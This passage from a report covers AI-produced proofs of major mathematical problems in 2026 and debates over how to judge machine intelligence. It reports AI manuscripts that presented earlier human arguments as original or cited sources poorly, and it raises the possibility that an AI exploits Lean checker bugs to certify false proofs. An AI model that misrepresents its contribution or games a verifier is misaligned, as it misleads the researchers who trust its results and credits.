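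The sources a model could consult also matter. Price's prompt for problem 1196 told ChatGPT not to search the internet, according to a comment in the discussion started by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. Such an instruction is a weaker safeguard than disabling the search tool. OpenAI's announcement of the unit-distance result does not state whether the model could search the web. Search access matters less when there was no existing solution to find, but it still affects how much credit the model deserves for combining the parts of the proof.

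Successes mean little without the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues published theirs, which is unusual.

| Stage of the Aletheia project | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
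| Apparently new solutions, complete or partial | 5 |

Fifty of the correct answers relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended and that often made it trivial. Feng and colleagues thought the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems they settled. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because eight of the 13 had already been solved in the literature and some of the 700 may not have been open.

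Wood similarly noted that the unit-distance disproof does not show how often models have wrongly claimed a proof. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, so this success came from a larger number of attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this problem by choosing 68 difficult conjectures in August 2026, before testing any models. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proof in Lean. The models had no internet access but could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. The only model that succeeded solved about 3% of the conjectures, which works out at roughly $10,000 per solution. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

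## Major theorems proved in 2026 and what was new in the proofs

OpenAI posted that release, containing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 6 October 2026. The company sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, each with a solution to an open problem or some progress on one. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

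Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A person who writes one prompt can choose the problem and add hints, but can't steer the proof once the model has started. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average effort was equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and Lean code for many, but not all, of the proofs. The announcement does not state whether the model could search the web.

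The table lists four of the results that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, picked out, with his comments on them.

| Result | In plain terms | Aaronson's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in about n^(9/4) steps | Computers can multiply two n × n tables of numbers in fewer steps than anyone had shown | The approach is completely different from the one behind the old record of about n^2.373 |
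| L = BPL | A program with very little memory does not need to toss coins | Nobody seriously doubted it |
| Unitary synthesis | A quantum computer can carry out any operation on n qubits efficiently if it can consult a suitable table of yes/no answers | Most experts expected the opposite |
| Parity is not in QAC⁰ | A certain kind of shallow quantum circuit cannot tell whether a list has an odd number of ones | Many researchers had been closing in on it |

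These are first impressions. Aaronson wrote them the day after the release, when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The best-known result in the release is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each variable can take k values and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. With k = 3 and arithmetic modulo 3, the constraints could be

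y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 2.

Adding them gives 0 = 4, which is false modulo 3, so no choice of values satisfies all three. The values x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2 satisfy the first two.

Whether all the constraints can hold at once is easy to check. An algorithm can pick a value for one variable, use the constraints to work out the others, and try the next value if this leads to a contradiction. According to the conjecture, for any small ε there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some choice of values satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles where no choice satisfies more than ε of them. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.) If the conjecture is true, then for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives.

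Proofs in this area usually encode each value as a long table of bits, so that a test can check it by reading only a few of them. In the long code for k = 3, the table has one entry for each string of three bits, from 000 to 111. The value 2 becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, because those are the second bits of the eight strings. A noise test takes a random string, flips each of its bits with a small probability, and checks that the table's entries for the two strings match. A codeword rarely fails because each entry depends on only one bit of its string, while a table whose entries depend on many bits fails more often.

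OpenAI's proof uses a noise test but a different code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked towards the conjecture for much of her career, read the manuscript on the evening of the release and sent her impressions to her husband, Aaronson, who published them. She described "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively and different from both the long code and its more compact relative, the short code. She still thinks there may be a proof with another code that she considers natural.

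Moshkovitz found the manuscript almost impossible to read without AI. She asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what the noise test was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims throughout the paper. The citations were often irrelevant, and the paper invoked earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results.

Her reaction is good evidence of novelty, since she knows the codes a specialist would try first and did not recognise this one. But it is one reader's opinion after one evening, and confusing citations make a source harder to spot. Because the proof has a Lean certificate, mathematicians can rely on the theorem before anyone has understood the proof.

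The problem had already attracted plenty of attention. In Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Ben Brubaker reports that Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, heard rumours of an AI proof on 11 September. Three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which for large enough s is

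ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers except 1. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every number at which the function is zero should have real part 1/2.

The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about prime numbers. If each whole number x had a chance of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to n never gets much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

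On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. In the accompanying note, he calls the proof a descendant of Stepanov's argument, which settles a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where the problem reduces to counting the solutions of an equation over a finite number system.

Stepanov's idea uses the fact that a polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeated zeros separately. Suppose someone can construct a polynomial that has a zero of multiplicity m at each of the N solutions. Then mN ≤ D, so

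N ≤ D/m.

With degree D = 1,000 and multiplicity m = 10, there are at most 100 solutions. A higher multiplicity gives a better bound as long as the degree does not grow too fast. Multiplicity can be found by taking derivatives. For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2 because the polynomial and its first two derivatives are zero there, but its third derivative is not. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace multiplicity in the original problem.

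Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" setting, one of which was itself new. He then guided the work to the corresponding situation in number theory, which involves automorphic forms, functions with an unusually rich set of symmetries. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another with different symmetries. The toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, in which each lift would serve the same purpose as multiplicity.

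The proof adds up log p for every power of a prime p up to some limit X, and Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is 100 lifts when X is 10,000. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. He writes that Claude made tens of equally striking suggestions and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Some steps are harder to assign to one or the other. Alpöge had been using an analogy with function fields to search for a determinant that would play the role of Stepanov's polynomial. He was confident of success once he and Claude had found one that gave multiplicity 2 and saw that more lifts gave more multiplicity. But he has little mastery of the automorphic forms that the rest of the proof needed. For those parts he paraphrases a summary by Claude, which he warns might make no sense.

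Alpöge took part in the work and is employed by the company that makes Claude, and he wrote this account within days of the result. His description of the overall division of labour is convincing because he claims less credit than he could have. By his account, humans contributed much more than they did to most of OpenAI's October results, where the model got one prompt.

Related results had appeared shortly before the proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that an earlier AI result had shown that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line with real part 1/2. Alpöge recognised another argument, released by OpenAI, as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Noah Snyder linked to an announcement that Alessandro Masullo might have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis several months earlier. If Masullo's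 proof is correct, it affects who was first, but it would affect whether Claude's proof counts as retrieval only if Claude could have read it.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released only the Lean code, without a paper. He had generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages, whose first theorem began by noting that a real number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. He decided that posting it would be inappropriate.

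The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, based on four checks.

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
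3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step follows from the ones before. Lean's own checker and several others, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have hidden an unproved assumption.

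The fourth check matters because Lean has had faults. Aaronson points out that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. To get a false proof past several independent checkers, the AI would have to find a fault in each. By 20 November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

A reader can confirm what Alpöge and Claude proved by reading two short files, one with the statements and one that derives them from theorems in the other 175,185 files. Finding out how the proof works is much harder. pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* maps the files by field and uses another user's outline of the code to mark where the steps in Alpöge's note seem to be. Some of these locations rest on weak evidence, and the fields, which were assigned by a program, match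 a language model's reading only about half the time.

Alpöge expected much shorter arguments to follow fairly quickly, though he had not yet had time to look for one. Aaronson thought mathematicians would probably need years to reconstruct the ideas.

A Lean certificate doesn't show where a proof came from. Lean would accept both the well-known pairing argument for 1 + 2 + … + n and an argument nobody had thought of before.

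### Yang–Mills theory

In 1954 Yang and Mills wrote down a type of theory that physicists now use to describe the forces between elementary particles, including the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate successfully with the quantum version, but nobody had proved that a theory with all the required properties exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a theory exists for pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains the carriers of the force but no matter. The Millennium Prize problem also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", a smallest possible energy above that of empty space.

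OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists instead of publishing it. Lausson (2026) reported in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* that a group of nine mathematicians that advises on AI asked for the proof to be released immediately. The physicists refused to publish it before they had checked it, according to Lausson's second article, *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (2026).

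The committee checking OpenAI's Lean proof of the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory spent much of its effort on the definitions. In a statement of 3 November, the committee wrote that it was checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Experts had agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof, but for Yang-Mills OpenAI supplied both the formal statement and the proof.

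Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the formal theorem was slightly too weak, because it did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. If a definition leaves out a property that everyone takes for granted, Lean will certify a theorem about something else. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and the proof passed them, so the announced result stands.

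The committee also found that the manuscript did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. The committee's November statement does not identify that work or estimate how much of the construction was new. The finding is still relevant to the question of retrieval because it means that a substantial part of the proof came from people. A reader who relied on the manuscript's citations would overestimate the model's contribution.

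### Navier–Stokes and the private prompts

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations is more serious, because it concerns work that was not public. The equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of density 1 that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force such as stirring. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can "blow up", reaching a singularity in finite time.

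On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that blow-up can happen. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company had started work on the problem on 1 September. OpenAI had formalised the whole proof in Lean. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge had checked proofs of three results in Lean, but held back a fourth, about blow-up in a version of the equations with weaker viscosity, because Lean had not finished checking it.

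Buckmaster said he did not know how OpenAI had reconstructed the details of his and Alpöge's approach so quickly. The two had been using Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and had thought their prompts were private. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether the model had access to those prompts. By Buckmaster's account, Bubeck said no, but would not say whether the model had been trained on user data.

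The allegation is unproven, and there are other explanations for the similarity. Both groups started from the programme by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which itself had predecessors. Quanta Magazine traces the field's progress through a 2013 result on blow-up in a rotating cylinder of fluid without viscosity and several later results, including a 2019 paper. The speed is also weaker evidence than it seemed in September, because a month later OpenAI published hundreds of results that took an average of about three hours each.

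If the prompts did enter the training data, the model could have recalled an approach that no search of the literature would find. First Proof's contributors guarded against this by trying their problems only on a service that kept no data. Mathematicians who develop a proof with a company's ordinary tools have this protection only if the company's data policy provides it, and outsiders cannot check whether the company follows its policy.

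OpenAI's proof depends on an outside force f, which the prize problem allows. Many experts, however, think of the problem as one about a fluid with no outside force (f = 0). Scientific American reports that it is unclear whether the method can be extended to that case, because the force is so central to it.

### Do the proofs only recombine known techniques?

Some mathematicians accept that the proofs are correct but see them as combinations of other people's ideas. This view took shape in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had produced at a total cost of about $2,000. OpenAI wrote at first that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two cases in which specialists disputed this.

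One result improves the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but the manuscript presented the argument as original. Miller called this systematic and thought it pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper.

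The other result is about groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as desired. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra found one that is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, an author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

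Scientific American's article concludes that the model's strength is patience in assembling pieces and that it made no profound leap. The two results should be judged separately. If the decisive argument in the ball-packing proof came from the 2016 paper, the model retrieved the hardest part, whether from its weights or from a search. For the other result, nobody had put the two papers together before, so the key step is a derivation by the definition used here, as with the unit-distance conjecture.

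Trying every combination is also a poor explanation for how a model finds a good one. If a field has 10,000 known techniques and a proof needs three of them, there are about 167 billion ways to choose the three, and trying them all in three hours would mean testing about 15 million a second. A model that finds the right three in that time has to discard nearly all the others without trying them. It may do this by following patterns in how mathematicians have combined techniques before, but applying those patterns to new cases takes more than recall.

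The claim also fits some results better than others. The code in the Unique Games proof was unfamiliar to a specialist, and the new method for matrix multiplication is unlike its predecessors. Claude's chain of √X theta lifts uses a known operation, but its length surprised a number theorist who had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. Experts may still find sources for any of these. The non-sofic group stunned Fournier-Facio until he studied the proof as he would have studied a person's, and most of the October proofs have had far less scrutiny.

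People build on earlier work too. Buckmaster and Alpöge followed a programme that others had begun, and the Riemann proof builds on Stepanov's. Very little human mathematics would count as new if new proofs could not use known techniques. It is more useful to compare a proof with its closest predecessor and judge how far it goes beyond it, but missing citations make this hard. A model may recall an argument without recalling who published it, and then it cannot separate its own contribution from earlier work.

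A later pair of proofs shows two companies' systems reaching the same theorem. It concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, which is like the determinant but without minus signs:

| Table | Determinant | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| First row a, b; second row c, d | ad − bc | ad + bc |

A computer can find the determinant of an n × n table using a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of n. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that this is impossible for the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI's October release had already raised a related lower bound, on the size of the determinant needed to express the permanent, from about n² to about n³.

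On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the full conjecture, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two bounds. For some positive constant c, which may differ between the proofs, the number of operations is at least

n^(c(log n)^(1/3)) according to Anthropic's proof, and

n^(c(log n)^(1/4)) according to OpenAI's.

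In both bounds the exponent grows with n, so no fixed power of n is enough. Anthropic's bound is stronger for large n. The different bounds suggest that neither proof simply copies the other. The timing suggests that the ideas needed were within reach of the existing literature, as is common with independent discoveries of the same result. However, OpenAI may already have had its proof and released it because of Anthropic's announcement.

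## What the evidence implies for judging intelligence

People can agree on this evidence and still disagree about whether language models are intelligent, because they use different standards. OpenAI has claimed that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, has begun. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* questions whether GPT-6 Astra has demonstrated general intelligence. The answer depends partly on whether we judge a system by its results, how it gets them or how much training it needed.

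### Block's table of conversations

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in an hour of typed conversation with a judge. Its programmers have written down every conversation of that length in which the machine's replies make sense. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and types the next line. Block thought the machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking. If he was right, two systems can behave identically although only one is intelligent, so behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence.

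Such a table would be too large to exist, just as the products of all eight-digit numbers are too many for any model to store. If the judge has 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, 27 turns allow 10⁸¹ conversations, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Hector Levesque made the same point about arithmetic in 2009. A book listing the sum of every set of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so anyone who reliably gets such sums right must be using some method of addition.

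Block expected this reply and answered that the machine only has to be conceivable, which is enough to show that behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence. But someone judging a real system needs to rule out only physically possible explanations, and a complete table is not one of them.

Nanda's modular addition network is a small, real example of the difference Block had in mind. When it switched from memory to calculation, its answers to the training sums stayed the same, but its answers to new pairs of numbers changed. So a tester who picks the right questions can detect a difference in method from behaviour, though in this case inspecting the weights revealed it sooner.

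### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published in 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to using skill as a measure of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Greatly simplified, the measure is the average over many tasks of

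generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already seen. Priors are the knowledge built into the system, and experience is what it has learned from data. Suppose two learners each start with 10 units of priors and reach the same skill on the same task. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 9,990, the first scores 500 times as high.

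Language models look inefficient by this standard. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 330,000 times as many. The comparison somewhat overstates the child's efficiency, because it leaves out the priors that humans get from evolution, which Chollet's measure also counts.

The result also depends on how much of the learner's earlier training is counted. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proved one of First Proof's lemmas after taking in fewer than 5,000 tokens, which is very efficient if the finished model is the learner. If the learner is the untrained network, all the relevant training data must be included. By the same rule, a mathematician's twenty years of study should be included.

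Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to limit how much a solver can rely on prior knowledge or training data. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks but did not consider o3 to be AGI. When Chollet's foundation released a harder second version in March 2025, it began reporting the cost per puzzle alongside the score. A third version, previewed that July, uses small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the aim as well as the rules.

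In an interview published by CMSWire, Demis Hassabis expressed a related view, calling learning "synonymous with intelligence". The interviewer objected that today's models can look things up without the underlying model changing. But Hassabis was talking about the ability to learn in any field, while Chollet's measure also accounts for how much data the learning takes.

Experiments that control the training give Chollet some support. In *OMEGA*, training rarely helped a small model solve problems that needed a different method. This is not a fixed limit, since much larger models have since found new methods for open problems. But it shows that success on familiar problems is weak evidence of how well a model will learn unfamiliar ones.

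### Approximate retrieval and stochastic parrots

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has described what language models do as approximate retrieval. A database returns the exact record it stored, whereas a language model reconstructs something that resembles its training data and may be wrong. His group tested this with puzzles about stacking blocks, including a version that kept the rules but replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. These results fit neither a solver that relies only on the rules, which should do equally well on both versions, nor one that relies only on remembered plans, which should fail nearly all the renamed puzzles.

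By 2025 Kambhampati had adjusted his account for reasoning models, arguing that reinforcement learning gradually builds a checker's feedback into the model, which lets it do better than retrieval from ordinary text would. He still rejects the idea that a chain of thought is a record of thinking. In a 2025 experiment, his group trained small networks to write out the steps of a search algorithm as they solved mazes. Networks trained on steps copied from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on the right steps, and sometimes better.

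So written steps can help even when they make no sense as reasoning, though not on every task. The small language models that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested depended on the numbers in their working.

The main problem with "approximate retrieval" is that it is unclear what would count as evidence against it. If it means reproducing something close to a known solution, models should fail on problems far from the literature. First Proof's June results fit that prediction fairly well, but the unfamiliar code in the Unique Games proof does not. If the term also covers choosing known techniques and combining them in new ways, it fits every result so far, but it also fits most human proofs and so no longer distinguishes retrieval from reasoning.

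The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, which described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Readers find meaning in the output because they are used to text that a person meant. Bender has not softened this view. *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, describes chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text.

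The description makes one claim about mechanism and another about meaning. The claim about mechanism, that the process is "haphazard", fits poorly with the evidence from inside networks. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same feature for 6 + 9 when doing a sum and when predicting the year of a journal volume, although the two contexts share almost no wording.

The claim about meaning is harder to test with mathematics. Lean checks a proof without regard to what its symbols mean, so a correct proof cannot show that the model grasped the meaning. A model could also prove theorems without grasping their meaning, so Bender's view gives no grounds for predicting which theorems a model cannot prove.

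### The comparison with human mathematicians

Defenders of the models point out that mathematicians also spend years absorbing techniques and then recombine them. David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, gives a frank example in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). He considers a theorem in an old preprint the second best of his career. He writes that to prove it, one only has to "plagiarize" about a dozen classical papers, replacing their axioms with slightly more general ones. The proof then takes a few pages.

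If a model had produced Bessis's proof, a sceptic could call it retrieval with small changes. ChatGPT's adaptation of Schwartz's Möbius band proof was similar. The important difference is that Bessis chose the more general axioms, while First Proof's organisers gave ChatGPT the new kind of band. To judge people and models fairly, we have to ask in both cases who supplied the idea that made the adaptation worthwhile.

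A more radical defence is that results count, whatever produced them. This is right for anyone who only wants to use a theorem or method. An engineer who uses a faster way of multiplying matrices doesn't need to know whether its inventor derived it or recalled it. But the origin of a result matters for predicting what the system will do next, because a model that derived a proof is more likely to solve a similar problem than one that recalled it.

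Comparisons of overall ability have become outdated quickly. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though it granted that their results were stunning. It included Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis among those results, and three months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof.

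VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results. Anthropic (2026) described a similar division of work in theoretical physics that February, with people identifying the problem and models simplifying and generalising. People no longer always supply the initial strategies, because most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. But people still chose the problems, and a test that gives the model a problem cannot measure how well it would choose one.

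### The model, the tool and the extended mind

When ChatGPT answered with Wolfram's help, the skill could belong to ChatGPT alone or to ChatGPT and Wolfram together. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar question about people in 1998. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that if we would call a process part of thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

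Clark and Chalmers counted an object as part of a mind only under certain conditions. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it without checking, and wrote the address there because he had accepted it as true. The Wolfram plug-in met these conditions poorly. GPT-4 could not rely on getting an answer from it, as the 40 queries about the Hundred Years' War show, and the model had not written or accepted any of Wolfram's data beforehand.

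GPT-4 trusted the plug-in uncritically, which was sometimes a mistake. For example, it accepted 0.578 for a ratio that cannot be less than 1. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote it carefully, whereas each of the plug-in's replies depends on a request that may contain a new mistake.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, critics of the extended mind thesis, argue that connecting an object to a thinker does not make it part of the thinking. They imagine someone asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and being told that it was coupled to a mathematician. On their view, Wolfram Alpha would be a tool the model uses, and the computation would not be the model's own.

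Schools also have to judge mathematical ability with and without tools, and they do so without settling the philosophical question. GCSE mathematics in England, taken at about 16, has one paper without a calculator and two with one. A student who passes only the calculator papers can set up problems but is weak at arithmetic, while one who fails both kinds probably doesn't know what to calculate. Testing models with and without tools can distinguish the same two weaknesses. Most of GPT-4's completely wrong answers to Davis's calculation problems came from a bad set-up, which Wolfram Alpha could not fix.

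This suggests that people choosing a product should judge the whole system, including its tools and any program that calls the model repeatedly, while people asking what the model can do should credit it for setting up the problem but not for what the tool contributes. In First Proof's October round, GPT-6 Astra alone solved only two fewer problems than ProofCouncil, so most of ProofCouncil's success is due to the model.

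If location doesn't matter, as Clark and Chalmers's principle holds, a model deserves no more credit for recalling a proof idea from its weights than for fetching the same idea from a website. This seems right for the Möbius band problem, because the central idea came from Schwartz, whether ChatGPT remembered the paper or downloaded it.

Clark returned to the subject in a 2025 essay about thinking with generative AI. Alpöge's work with Claude looks like a good candidate for an extended mind, but it fails one of the original conditions because Alpöge did not simply trust Claude's summary of the parts on automorphic forms.

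### Understanding as a separate standard

A proof can be correct and new without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), Henry Cohn of MIT argues that understanding is the purpose of academic mathematics and that answers alone are worth much less. "Technical debt" is a software term for the work that a quick solution leaves for later.

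Cohn argues that, in practice, people who lack understanding often can't tell which question they need answered, so a machine that returns only answers will answer the wrong questions. Cohn also thinks that readers can't simply be handed understanding. They have to rebuild a result for themselves, which can take a whole community great effort. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture. Even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to follow it fully, and it has had little of the influence that such a proof should have.

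Cohn accepts that AI solutions may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas", but complains that the solutions are often messy, badly motivated and miserable to read, because current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining how they solved them. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. By Cohn's standard, it will be worth far more once somebody has extracted its ideas.

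The unit-distance disproof did better by the same standard, because mathematicians soon simplified it and built on its ideas. Models can also help explain proofs, as GPT-6 Astra did when Moshkovitz was reading the Unique Games proof. Cohn's standard therefore doesn't rule out all AI proofs. It measures what people gain from a proof rather than what the model understood.

Bessis says the hard part of the theorem in the preprint was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. After that, neither the exact statement nor the proof was hard. He later made his reputation by using one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, but he considers the definitions the better mathematics. He calls the formal side of the subject "official math" and the intuition behind it "secret math", and argues that the profession rewards theorems but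 gives no credit for definitions.

If Bessis is right, most tests of AI measure the part of mathematics that the profession rewards and leave out much of what makes mathematics possible. First Proof's referees marked proofs of statements that people had already formulated, so a perfect score would not show that a model could have invented the concepts in those statements. Some AI proofs contain new constructions, though, and mathematicians may turn the code in the Unique Games proof into a generally useful concept.

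Other mathematicians are more welcoming. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that by the start of the year, shock at AI's abilities had turned into something closer to wonder. Gowers and Shankar praised the unit-distance disproof, and their praise could be deserved even if the model understood nothing in the way a person does.

In *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University argues that a theory of understanding should be a theory of abilities to think and reason mathematically. Tests can check for such abilities, for example whether a model that solves a problem can also explain a step, notice a changed condition or adapt the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered round-table problem in only half of its attempts, so by this definition its understanding was partial. Someone who thinks understanding also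 requires conscious insight will not accept this definition, but no mathematical test could show whether a model understands in that sense.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed testing originality by training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

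By the 1911 cutoff, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. The remaining steps were to treat gravity as curvature of space and time and to find the equations that govern that curvature. A model that took those steps would be combining existing ideas in a new way, which this report counts as a derivation.

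Checking the result would be fairly easy, because a correct theory makes definite predictions. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. With G for the gravitational constant, M for the Sun's mass, c for the speed of light, and a and e for the size and elongation of the orbit, general relativity gives an extra shift per orbit of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

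which is 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds.

Astronomers knew about this discrepancy long before 1911, so a model could fit it without finding the right theory. Asaph Hall fitted it in 1894 by changing the exponent 2 in Newton's inverse-square law to 2.00000016. The bending of starlight is a better check. Einstein's 1911 paper gave an angle of 2GM/(c²R) for light grazing the Sun, where R is the Sun's radius. That is about 0.87 arcseconds, and general relativity doubles it to 1.75. A model that had found general relativity would give the larger angle, whereas one that recalled the literature of 1911 would give the smaller.

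Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail. In *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he distinguishes three kinds of inference:

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | The result |
| Induction | Many cases and their results | A rule |
| Abduction | A surprising result | A cause or new rule that would explain it |

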